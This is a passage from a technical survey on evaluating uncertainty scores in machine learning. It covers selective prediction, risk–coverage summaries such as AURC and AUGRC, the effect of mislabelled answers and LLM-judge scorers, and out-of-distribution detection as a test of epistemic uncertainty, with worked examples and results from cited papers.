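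The epistemic uncertainty in this example is the expected regret, given what the model can observe. Someone who had looked at every coin could compute the realised regret, which is 1 for each two-tailed coin and 0 for the rest. Rejecting the coins with the highest realised regret would remove actual mistakes and raise accuracy to 0.72 at a rejection rate of 10%. But if a coin's outcome is certain, knowing its realised regret means knowing the outcome.

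The aleatoric score does very well here because, like total uncertainty, it rejects the fair coins before the bag coins. This success depends on the mixture of inputs. If we replace the fair coins with bent ones that land heads 90% of the time, and again give the model this probability, their total uncertainty is 0.1, all of it aleatoric, and overall accuracy is 0.85. Rejecting half the inputs by aleatoric uncertainty now removes the bent coins and lowers accuracy to 0.8, while rejecting by epistemic uncertainty raises it to 0.9. Both scores estimate their own quantities perfectly in both cases, so their ranking reversed only because the noise in the data changed.

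Hofman and colleagues saw something similar when they rejected predictions by the separate components. With the 0/1 measures and 0/1 loss, the areas under the rejection curve on Covertype were 0.204 for total, 0.225 for aleatoric and 0.233 for epistemic uncertainty, where lower is better. On Poker Hand, they were 0.156, 0.236 and 0.193. Total uncertainty did best on both data sets, but aleatoric uncertainty came second on Covertype and epistemic uncertainty came second on Poker Hand.

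In the Poker Hand dataset, each input is five playing cards and the label is the type of hand they make. The cards determine the label, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero and all expected loss is regret. A perfect epistemic score would therefore match the best possible total score. The forest's epistemic score did clearly worse than its total score, so adding the aleatoric estimate improved the rejection order. That estimate should have been zero for every hand, so it must have included some of the forest's epistemic uncertainty. The poor epistemic curve does indicate a real fault in the score here, but we can distinguish it from the harmless failure with the coins only because we know the rules of poker.

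### The epistemic reject option

If accuracy after rejection is the wrong test for an epistemic score, there should be another task for which that score is the right one. Franc and Paplhám (2025) constructed such a task in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* by changing the penalty for answering. They kept the fixed penalty for rejecting, $\delta$, from Chow's rule, but set the penalty for each answer to its loss minus the loss of the best predictor that knows the true probabilities.

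Finding the best rule takes three steps.

1. The loss of the fully informed predictor does not depend on what the model answers. The best answer is therefore still the one with the lowest expected loss under the model's beliefs.
2. Averaged over those beliefs, the cost of answering on input $x$ is the expected regret, $\bar E(x)$.
3. As with Chow's rule, the model can treat each input separately, and it should reject when

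$$\bar E(x)>\delta.$$

For log loss, $\bar E(x)$ is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition. For squared loss in regression, it is the variance of the predicted mean across the candidate models. For 0/1 loss, it is the average of the candidates' largest probabilities minus the largest probability in $\bar p$. These measures were already widely used, and Franc and Paplhám's theorem shows that they are optimal for a particular decision.

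With $\delta=0.1$, the model in the coin example would reject every bag coin and answer on every fair one. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.3 does the reverse. The sensible choice between them depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a hospital refers rejected X-rays to a radiologist who reads them as well as anyone could, for a fee of $\delta$. An ambiguous X-ray is just as ambiguous to the radiologist, so the hospital expects to lose $A(x)+\delta$ if it refers the X-ray and $A(x)+E(x)$ if it keeps the model's answer. The aleatoric part $A(x)$ cancels, and the hospital should refer when the regret $E(x)$ exceeds the fee. If instead nobody answers after a rejection and each rejection has a fixed cost, the aleatoric part does not cancel and Chow's rule applies.

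The corresponding regret–coverage curve plots average regret on the retained inputs instead of average loss. The rearrangement proof still holds with regret as $c$, so ordering inputs by expected regret minimises the expected area under the curve. For the coins, average regret starts at 0.1. Rejecting half the inputs by epistemic uncertainty lowers it to 0, while rejecting half by total uncertainty raises it to 0.2, which mirrors the result for accuracy. However, computing this curve requires simulated data or many labels for each input.

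Franc and Paplhám simulated data by drawing a random cubic polynomial as the true function and adding noise whose level varied with the input. They trained on samples of different sizes and averaged the results over 3,000 trials. The epistemic score had the smallest area under the regret–coverage curve at every sample size. This was almost guaranteed, because the learner had the correct family of functions and knew the noise level. The results for the total-uncertainty score are more informative. With few training examples, it did almost as well as the epistemic score, because most of the total uncertainty was epistemic. As the training set grew, the epistemic part shrank and the total score's results approached those of a score based on noise alone.

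### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may care about both selective risk and regret. A hospital might want few wrong diagnoses among the model's answers, and also want the model to abstain on any X-ray that a better-informed reader would diagnose much better. Paplhám and colleagues formulate this as finding the selector with the largest coverage that keeps selective risk at or below a limit $r$ and average regret on the accepted inputs at or below a limit $\gamma$.

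They proved that if some selector can meet the limits, every optimal selector accepts the inputs for which

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x)+\lambda\,E(x)\;\le\;\tau,$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. The theorem uses the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. It assumes that their averages are finite and that the weighted score has a continuous distribution, which rules out large groups of tied inputs. The same family of rules is optimal if the user fixes a minimum coverage and one of the two limits, and minimises the other quantity.

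The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices. Let $\nu_r$ be the price of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ the price of regret, with a price of zero for a limit that does not constrain the solution. Accepting an input adds to coverage, which has the same value for every input, and it costs $\nu_r T(x)+\nu_\gamma E(x)$. The selector should accept whenever this cost is below some constant. Since $T=A+E$, the cost equals

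$$\nu_r A(x)+(\nu_r+\nu_\gamma)E(x).$$

Dividing by the sum of the two weights, $2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma$, gives the rule in the theorem with

$$\lambda=\frac{\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}.$$

If only the risk limit matters, $\nu_\gamma=0$ and $\lambda=1/2$. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty then have equal weight, and the rule orders inputs by total uncertainty, as in ordinary selective prediction. If only the regret limit matters, $\nu_r=0$ and $\lambda=1$, which gives the epistemic reject option. If $\nu_r=\nu_\gamma$, then $\lambda=2/3$, and epistemic uncertainty counts twice as much as aleatoric.

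Regret is part of risk, so an input with high regret uses up both the regret budget and the risk budget, while one with high noise uses up only the risk budget. The weight on aleatoric uncertainty therefore never exceeds the weight on epistemic uncertainty. This means no choice of limits makes aleatoric uncertainty alone the best score in general, and a separate rejection curve for an aleatoric measure does not correspond to any goal in this family. A curve for an epistemic measure does, but its vertical axis should show regret instead of accuracy.

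In the coin example, accepting a fair coin incurs a penalty of $0.5\nu_r$, and accepting a bag coin incurs $0.2\nu_r+0.2\nu_\gamma$. The selector should therefore reject bag coins first when regret is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as risk. The limits on selective risk and average regret can also be incompatible. If the selective risk must not exceed 0.3, fair coins can make up at most a third of the accepted inputs. The average regret is then at least 0.13, so no selector can also keep it below 0.1.

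Having only two kinds of coin violates the theorem's assumption about ties. Real data can violate it too under 0/1 loss, because regret is zero whenever the model picks the most probable label. An optimal selector may then have to accept a randomly chosen portion of the tied inputs. A larger problem in practice is that models only estimate $A$ and $E$, and the theorem does not cover how well a weighted sum of poor estimates will perform. Paplhám and colleagues measure the resulting shortfall with a score they call the Pareto gap.

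### When the components order inputs alike

The defence of separate curves is that inputs like the coins may be rare. An epistemic score misorders two inputs for the accuracy test only if the input with more epistemic uncertainty has less aleatoric uncertainty, and the aleatoric difference is larger. If aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rise together, ranking by either gives the same order as ranking by their sum or by any weighted sum in the theorem, so a bad curve counts against the score.

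Early experiments are consistent with this. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) compared two ways of estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and reported rejection curves for two data sets, averaged over 100 random splits. The curves rose for both types of uncertainty, and results on other data sets were very similar. The paper concludes that rejection seems to work well with either type.

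Paplhám and colleagues checked the true components on image collections with several human labels per image, treating the share of labellers who chose each class as its true probability. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the rank correlation between true risk and regret under log loss was 0.99. Regret made up 69% of the risk, so it largely determined how the images ranked by risk. Regret also had a correlation of 0.87 with the aleatoric part. One likely reason is that a network trained on single labels tends to be too confident about images that people find ambiguous, which makes both parts large on the same images.

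Training can weaken the agreement between risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on eight other image collections, once with a single label per image and once with the full distribution of labels. On the five collections with stable results, using full distributions instead of single labels lowered the median share of risk that was regret from 59% to 37%, and the median correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection of tree photographs, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.52. As a model learns the true probabilities, less of its risk comes from ignorance, so the defence is weakest for good models. Franc and Paplhám saw the same drop in the share of risk due to ignorance as their training sets grew.

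The correlation between the aleatoric part and the regret also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, it drops from 0.87 under log loss to 0.22 under 0/1 loss, and most published curves use 0/1 loss because they show accuracy. High correlations under log loss are therefore not enough to justify using an accuracy–rejection curve to test an epistemic score.

In regression, an epistemic score can apparently work almost as well for rejection as a total-uncertainty score, depending on how it measures the ensemble's disagreement. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, tested ensembles in which every network predicts a mean and a variance. They summarised rejection performance as a ratio, averaged over several data sets, for which lower is better. The total-uncertainty scores they recommend had ratios between 0.318 and 0.323.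 The epistemic score based on squared error, which is proportional to the variance of the networks' means, was close behind at 0.325, but the one based on log loss had a ratio of 0.397. A purely aleatoric score, the average of the networks' predicted variances, had a ratio of 0.357.

Even where the defence succeeds, it weakens one of the reasons for drawing separate curves. If aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both rank inputs in the same order as total uncertainty, a score for either can produce an excellent curve by merely copying the total. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, and for 13 of them the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.64 and 0.999. At a correlation of 0.999, the two rejection curves will be almost identical, whether or not either estimate is close to the quantity it is named after.

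## Reducing a rejection curve to one number

A benchmark that compares a dozen uncertainty measures on several data sets produces dozens of rejection curves, and many of them cross. Researchers therefore usually summarize each curve with one number. They compute this number in several ways, and the choice can change how the measures rank.

### Areas and pairs

The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed. Sort $n$ test predictions from most to least certain, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then

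$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k.$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. If the order is random, the expected AURC is the classifier's overall error rate $r$. Even a perfect order has an area above zero, because high coverages include some errors. On a large test set, this smallest possible area, $\mathrm{AURC}^*$, is close to $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$.

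Geifman and colleagues also defined the excess AURC, which is $\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*$. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, went a step further and divided the excess by the gap between a random and a perfect order:

$$\mathrm{NAURC}=\frac{\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*}{r-\mathrm{AURC}^*}.$$

This normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect order and 1, on average, for a random one.

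The AUROC for errors uses pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction instead of the area under the rejection curve. It is the share of all such pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score, with ties counted as half.

The newest of these summaries is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, whereas selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the area is

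$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

If we draw two test predictions at random and accept every prediction at least as certain as the second, AUGRC is the probability that the first is both accepted and wrong.

The ten predictions from the earlier example had errors at ranks 5, 9 and 10, where rank 1 is the most certain. Here they are next to a ranking with errors at 7, 8 and 9:

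| Errors at ranks | Error AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 10 | 18/21 = 0.857 | 0.075 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.22 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 18/21 = 0.857 | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 8, 9, 10 (perfect) | 1 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Random (expected) | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 1 |

Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. In the top row, the error at rank 5 is less certain than four correct predictions, and the other two errors are less certain than all seven, so the error is less certain in 18 of the pairs. In the next row, each error is less certain than six correct predictions, which also gives 18 pairs. The two rankings therefore have the same error AUROC and the same AUGRC, but the one with errors at ranks 7, 8 and 9 has a better AURC.

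(The formula for the perfect area would give 0.050 here instead of 0.065, because ten predictions are too few for it. On 10,000 test images from CIFAR-100, Geifman and colleagues found that the formula and the exact sum differed by only 0.00002.)

For a fixed predictor and test set, these five numbers can give only two rankings of uncertainty scores, one from AURC and one from the error AUROC. The excess and normalised AURC subtract and divide by constants, so they keep AURC's order. AUGRC falls linearly as the error AUROC rises, so those two also give the same ranking.

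### The weight of an error at each rank

An error at rank $j$ adds $\frac1n\left(\frac1j+\dots+\frac1n\right)$ to AURC, which follows from the weighted sum in the proof that expected loss is the best ordering. With ten predictions, an error adds 0.293 at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.010 at rank 10. The amount an error adds to AUGRC falls in equal steps, from 0.095 at rank 1 to 0.005 at rank 10.

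Moving an error from rank $j$ to rank $j+1$ therefore lowers AURC by $1/(jn)$, which is larger near the top of the ranking than near the bottom. The same move lowers AUGRC by $1/n^2$ at any rank. In the example, going from errors at ranks 5, 9 and 10 to errors at ranks 7, 8 and 9 moves one error down two places and two errors up one place each. These moves cancel in AUGRC, but they reduce AURC, because moving the error down from rank 5 lowers it by 0.037 and moving the other two up from ranks 9 and 10 raises it by only 0.024.

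Zhou and colleagues derived the AURC weights for a very large test set. The weight of an error is $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of all predictions that are at least as certain as that error, and the average weight is 1. An error at the edge of the most certain 1% has a weight of 4.6, an error in the middle of the ranking has 0.69, and an error at the edge of the least certain 10% has 0.11. AURC therefore weights the error at the 1% edge more than six times as heavily as the middle one, while AUGRC weights it about twice as heavily.

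### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC averages the wrong quantity, selective risk. Selective risk is useful to a patient whose X-ray the classifier has already accepted at a fixed threshold. But a benchmark that covers all thresholds has to assess the system before anyone chooses one. They think it should use the generalised risk, which is the probability that the classifier accepts an input and misclassifies it.

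They set out five requirements for a summary across thresholds:

1. It responds to both the accuracy of the classifier and the ordering of its predictions.
2. It improves whenever accuracy or ordering improves and the other stays fixed.
3. It judges an ordering by how many swaps separate it from the perfect one.
4. It works with any confidence score.
5. It works with any loss.

They conclude that AURC breaks requirements 2 and 3, that the error AUROC ignores accuracy, and that only AUGRC satisfies all five requirements. The ten predictions are enough to show AURC breaking requirement 2. With errors at ranks 4, 9 and 10, the error AUROC is 17/21 and the AURC is 0.141. Moving the errors to ranks 6, 7 and 9 leaves accuracy unchanged and worsens the error AUROC to 16/21, but it improves the AURC to 0.134.

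However, this is a fault only if error AUROC is the right definition of a good ordering. AUGRC is a function of accuracy and error AUROC, so it necessarily passes a test that changes one of them at a time. Someone who thinks a mistake at rank 4 should be penalised more than AUROC does would count the same example in favour of AURC.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on 6 data sets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on 5 of them. They used 500 resampled versions of each test set to check that the rankings were stable.

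They compared two methods on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers trains a network with an extra option to abstain and uses the value of that option as its score. The other method uses the entropy of the average prediction over several MC-dropout runs. DeepGamblers had both the higher accuracy and the higher error AUROC, yet it ranked eighth by AURC, while the dropout method ranked fifth. When ranked by AUGRC instead, DeepGamblers rose to third and the dropout method fell to seventh.

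Only four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among the most certain 27% of its predictions, but these four accounted for much of its poor AURC. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

### Who should care about confident errors

Generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so at any single coverage the two rank systems the same way. AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they average selective risk over coverages. AURC weights all coverages equally, while AUGRC weights each in proportion to its size, so selective risk at 10% coverage counts a tenth as much as at full coverage.

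A natural reply to the objection is that a user who plans to act on only the surest predictions cares most about low coverages, where only the confident errors remain. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested 16 confidence scores on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main summary because it emphasises mistakes that no analyst would be asked to review. The 16 scores ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That is compatible with the changes Traub and colleagues found, since a correlation this high still allows swaps near the top.

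Other recent work has also kept AURC, in one case as a training target. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models that state a confidence with each answer. The reward for each answer was its AURC weight, positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, so the models gained or lost most on their most confident answers. Luo and colleagues justify this weighting on the ground that those answers stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises. Their models had clearly better risk–coverage trade-offs than models trained for correctness or calibration.

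Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, object that AURC puts extremely large weights on examples at the top of the ranking, where the order usually means little. A modern network may give thousands of images a probability above 0.999, and their order is close to random. Their own training loss, designed to improve calibration, keeps the weight from growing once confidence passes a chosen level.

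The reply works for a user who will operate at low coverage, but it is weaker for a general benchmark, and no average helps someone who already knows the coverage they need. At 50% coverage, the ranking with errors at 5, 9 and 10 has a selective risk of 1/5, and the one with errors at 7, 8 and 9 has none. At 80% coverage, the first has a risk of 1/8 and the second has 2/8. A hospital that wants the classifier to handle 80% of its X-rays should therefore choose the first ranking, even though AURC puts it last and AUGRC scores the two equally.

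*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for two systems with the same accuracy, one system's risk–coverage curve is never worse than the other's if and only if its ROC curve, the plot whose area is the AUROC, is never worse. At equal accuracy, AURC and the error AUROC can therefore contradict each other only if the curves cross. In that case it is better to print the curves, or the risk at the coverage of interest. Traub and colleagues also suggest computing the area over only the relevant range.

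### Better predictions with no better ordering

All of these comparisons held accuracy fixed. When accuracy varies, AURC mixes the quality of the predictor with the quality of the uncertainty score. For example, a classifier with a 5% error rate and random uncertainty scores has an expected AURC of 0.05, and so does a classifier with a 30% error rate whose scores rank every error as more uncertain than every correct prediction.

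Cattelan and Silva studied 84 networks trained on ImageNet and found that some were very accurate but surprisingly bad at ranking their own mistakes. One of these, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below a 5% error rate at any coverage, and its error rate rose when it answered on fewer images. Cattelan and Silva then rescaled each network's raw outputs before computing the confidence score. This left the predictions unchanged but let EfficientNet-V2-XL reach a 2% error rate while answering on 55% of the images. After the rescaling, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each network did at selective classification. Ranking well-tuned networks by AURC is therefore close to ranking them by accuracy, and it offers little evidence about uncertainty.

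Excess AURC, which was meant to allow fair comparisons across problems, is always 0 for a perfect score. But a random score gets about 0.05 on the classifier with a 5% error rate and 0.25 on the one with a 30% error rate, although it is equally useless on both. Normalising fixes this by giving a random score 1 in both cases. It does not change the relative weights of confident and unconfident errors, so Traub and colleagues' objection to AURC also applies to the normalised version.

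There is also a problem that no rescaling can fix. Ding and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and deliberately made it worse by turning its least certain correct predictions into errors. The altered network is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. In the table below, the accuracy, error AUROC and AURC come from their experiment, and the other three columns are calculated from these with the formulas above.

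| Network | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 | 0.071 | 0.0039 |
| With 300 more errors | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.0061 | 0.0030 | 0.041 | 0.0043 |

The error AUROC, the excess AURC and the normalised AURC all improve, even though the network has become worse. The new errors are easy to detect because the network already gave them high uncertainty, and many easy errors improve any metric that measures only detection. AURC and AUGRC get worse, as they should, because they also count the errors.

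AURC and AUGRC are suitable for choosing between complete systems, each with its own predictor and uncertainty score. Even the normalised AURC compares uncertainty scores fairly only if they rank the same predictions.

### Ties, pooling and small test sets

Some scores take only a few distinct values, so many inputs can tie. The zero-one epistemic score, for instance, is 0 on every input where all the networks predict the same label. The order of tied inputs is arbitrary, and if the software leaves them in the order of the data file, the area under the curve depends on that order.

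Suppose the predictions at ranks 5 to 8 in the example all have the same score. One of the four is wrong. AURC is 0.116 if the wrong prediction comes first and 0.065, the perfect value, if it comes last. Herzog and colleagues avoid this dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders within each group of tied predictions, as does Gogulapati (2026) in *ShiftGuard*. In the example, that gives 0.089.

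Pooling can distort the area too. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, classified 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, using five-fold cross-validation. This means training five models, each tested on a different fifth of the images. They compared a single network with an ensemble of two and computed AURC in two ways:

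| System | Mean AURC of the five folds | AURC of all predictions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

Albzour and Lam fitted a separate temperature in each fold, so a confidence of 0.99 in one fold was not necessarily as reliable as 0.99 in another. Pooling the folds sorts all these values into one list even so, which made the single network look much worse and the ensemble slightly better. Herzog and colleagues, whose malware data span 30 months, likewise ranked the apps within each month and averaged the results.

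The pooled area can also depend heavily on very few observations. The single network made 31 errors, and its most confident error came after 18.3% of the predictions. By the weight formula, that error contributes about 0.0019 to the pooled area, or roughly a quarter of it. The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds, which is better evidence than the pooled gap. However, it missed 14 abnormal images, against 10 for the single network, and AURC counts a missed abnormality like any other error. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that any summary computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers has this limitation.

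On small test sets, the AURC also depends on how it is calculated. Zhou and colleagues analyse both the usual estimate and one that gives an error at rank $j$ the logarithmic weight $\frac1n\ln\frac{n+1}{j}$. Both approach the same value as the test set grows, but the logarithmic one is always lower. For errors at ranks 5, 9 and 10, it gives 0.108 instead of 0.116, a difference more than half as large as the one between the two rankings in the example. AURCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same estimate.

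### Wrong correctness labels

Every number in this section depends on knowing which predictions are wrong, and a wrong test label can make a correct prediction look like an error.

In a test set of 10,000 images, a single false error at rank 1 adds about 0.001 to AURC, more than a fifth of the original network's total in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The same error would add only 0.0001 to AUGRC, or about 3% of that network's total.

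False errors are also likely to appear near the top of the confidence ranking. A good classifier makes very few real mistakes among its most certain predictions, so when one of these disagrees with its label, the label may well be wrong. The confident errors that Traub and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. This is a stronger argument against AURC than the five requirements, because it also applies to users who want confident errors to weigh heavily. They want that weight to fall on real errors, but AURC gives the same weight to faulty labels. At least for images, this is easy to fix by checking the few most confident errors and correcting any wrong labels before computing the area.

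The problem is larger for language models. A model may answer in a full sentence when the reference answer is a single name, so researchers use an automatic scorer to decide whether the two match. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied how the scorer's mistakes affect the error AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

Suppose first that the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, once we know whether the answer is really correct. Let $t$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $s$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

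$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(t+s-1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $t=0.95$ and $s=0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.86 appears as 0.77 and a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.725. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the ranking of the methods stays the same, as long as $t+s$ is greater than 1.

The ranking can change if the scorer's mistakes and the uncertainty score share a cause, such as answer length. A common uncertainty score is the negative of the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. This probability multiplies one factor per token, each below 1, so long answers tend to look more uncertain. Many automatic scorers also penalise length. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much the wording overlaps with the reference answer, and its usual version gives a lower mark to a correct answer with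 extra words.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half are short and half are long, and 80% of each half are correct. Length therefore carries no information about correctness, and its true AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. If the scorer marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, 60 answers count as correct, 40 of them short, and 40 count as wrong, 30 of them long. The measured AUROC of length then rises to 0.71.

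Santilli and colleagues observed this effect when they tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering data sets and four open models with about seven billion parameters each. They tried seven scorers, keeping everything else fixed, and the ranking of the methods changed with the scorer. Answer length did about as well as real uncertainty methods under scorers that compared wording or text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). When another language model judged the answers, answer length ranked last.

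Four people graded each of 450 answers as a check on which scorers to trust. The language-model judges matched the human grades most often. Several other scorers depended heavily on the cut-off that turns a similarity into "correct" or "wrong", and the best cut-off varied between data sets. The measured AUROC of an uncertainty method can therefore depend on the cut-off, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.

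Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, but only after checking them against human grades on the task at hand. A judge can be biased, for example towards a certain writing style, and an uncertainty score may depend on the same feature, which can inflate the score's AUROC. The risk is greatest if the same model both judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, because its judging errors may then correlate with its confidence.

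## Out-of-distribution detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

An accuracy–rejection curve measures how well a score captures total uncertainty, so an accurate epistemic score can do badly on it. Researchers therefore often test epistemic measures with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the score has to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that come from another source.

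### Running the test

1. Train a classifier on one source, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Collect test inputs from the same source and add inputs from another, such as SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for every input.
4. Compute the AUROC over all pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar input, where a pair is in the right order if the unfamiliar input has the higher score.

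Suppose three familiar pictures have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar pictures have scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The unfamiliar picture with 0.3 scores higher than two of the familiar ones, and the one with 0.8 scores higher than all three. Five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The test doesn't require labels for what the pictures show, because it uses only the source of each picture, which whoever assembled the test set knows for certain.

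*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is an early description of the test. It proposed one simple score, the largest predicted probability, for detecting both out-of-distribution inputs and a classifier's mistakes. Many other detectors followed, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is now a standard benchmark for comparing them on images.

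### Why unfamiliar inputs should get high scores

The argument for treating detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A model knows little about inputs from a source that its training data left out.
2. An epistemic measure expresses how little the model knows about an input.
3. A good epistemic measure therefore gives higher scores to inputs from the other source, and a higher AUROC indicates a better measure.

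Hofman and colleagues make this intuitive argument when they write that a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty on a domain it has not seen in training, but each step of the argument can fail.

Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly brighter images. The source has changed, but pneumonia may look the same. If so, a pneumonia classifier has no more epistemic uncertainty about the new images than about the old ones, and a good measure of that uncertainty should not separate them.

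"How little the model knows" is also ambiguous. Regret, and estimates of it such as mutual information, concern the probabilities of the labels for a given input, not where the input came from. A model can estimate those probabilities well even for an input very unlike its training data.

The conclusion also requires familiar inputs to have low epistemic uncertainty. But a training set of ten thousand X-rays may include only two patients with a rare disease. A good measure should give a third patient with the disease a high score, and the test would count this against the measure because the X-ray came from the same hospital as the training data.

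### New classes and changed appearance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from the training data, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an airplane. A covariate shift changes an input's appearance but not its label, as when the same classifier receives a cartoon of a cat.

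If an input's class is new to the classifier, every answer it can give is wrong, so it should clearly abstain, but it is not obvious what its epistemic uncertainty should be. Suppose a classifier knows only "car" and "truck" and receives a dog. Under 0/1 loss, its answer has a loss of 1, as does the best answer available to it, so the regret is 0. The regret is 1 only if we compare the classifier with a predictor that can answer "dog".

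If only an input's appearance has changed, it still has a right answer, and the model may well give it. Many users would prefer a right answer to a rejection. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and augment training data to keep predictions stable under such changes, so those predictions are a poor way to detect the changes.

Some test sets mix the two kinds of shift. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect images from six other collections. The table gives results for five of them, using the largest predicted probability as the score. The last column gives the share of each collection that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

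| Other source | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.99 | 2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.94 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.83 | 77% |
| Cars | 0.70 | 97% |

The last two collections, on which the score seems to fail, contain new pictures of classes that are already in CIFAR-10: cats, dogs and automobiles. A network that confidently labels a photographed car "automobile" is right, but the test penalises its confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* has a separate "full-spectrum" setting that counts familiar classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution.

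Benchmarks also distinguish near shifts from far ones. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is a near shift because it contains similar photographs of other things, while house numbers are a far shift. The choice of shift can affect which method performs best, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that detectors perform inconsistently across data sets. But when Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods for a CIFAR-10 network, the rankings on near and far shifts had a correlation of 0.92.

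### The best detector compares two densities

Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, which says how common an input like $x$ is in the training source, and let $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ be the density in the other source. Paplhám and colleagues use a classical result of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that the best possible score for detection is the ratio

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

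The proof is short. Let $R^*$ be the set of inputs whose ratio is above some threshold $\tau$, and let $R$ be any other set that contains the same share of familiar inputs. The difference $p_{\text{ood}}(x)-\tau p_{\text{id}}(x)$ is positive for every input in $R^*$ and zero or negative for every other input. No set can therefore collect a larger total of this difference than $R^*$ does:

$$\int_{R^*}\big(p_{\text{ood}}-\tau p_{\text{id}}\big)\,dx\;\ge\;\int_{R}\big(p_{\text{ood}}-\tau p_{\text{id}}\big)\,dx.$$

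The two sets contain the same share of familiar inputs, so the terms with $\tau$ on both sides cancel. Therefore $R^*$ contains at least as large a share of the unfamiliar inputs as $R$. This holds for every false-alarm rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC.

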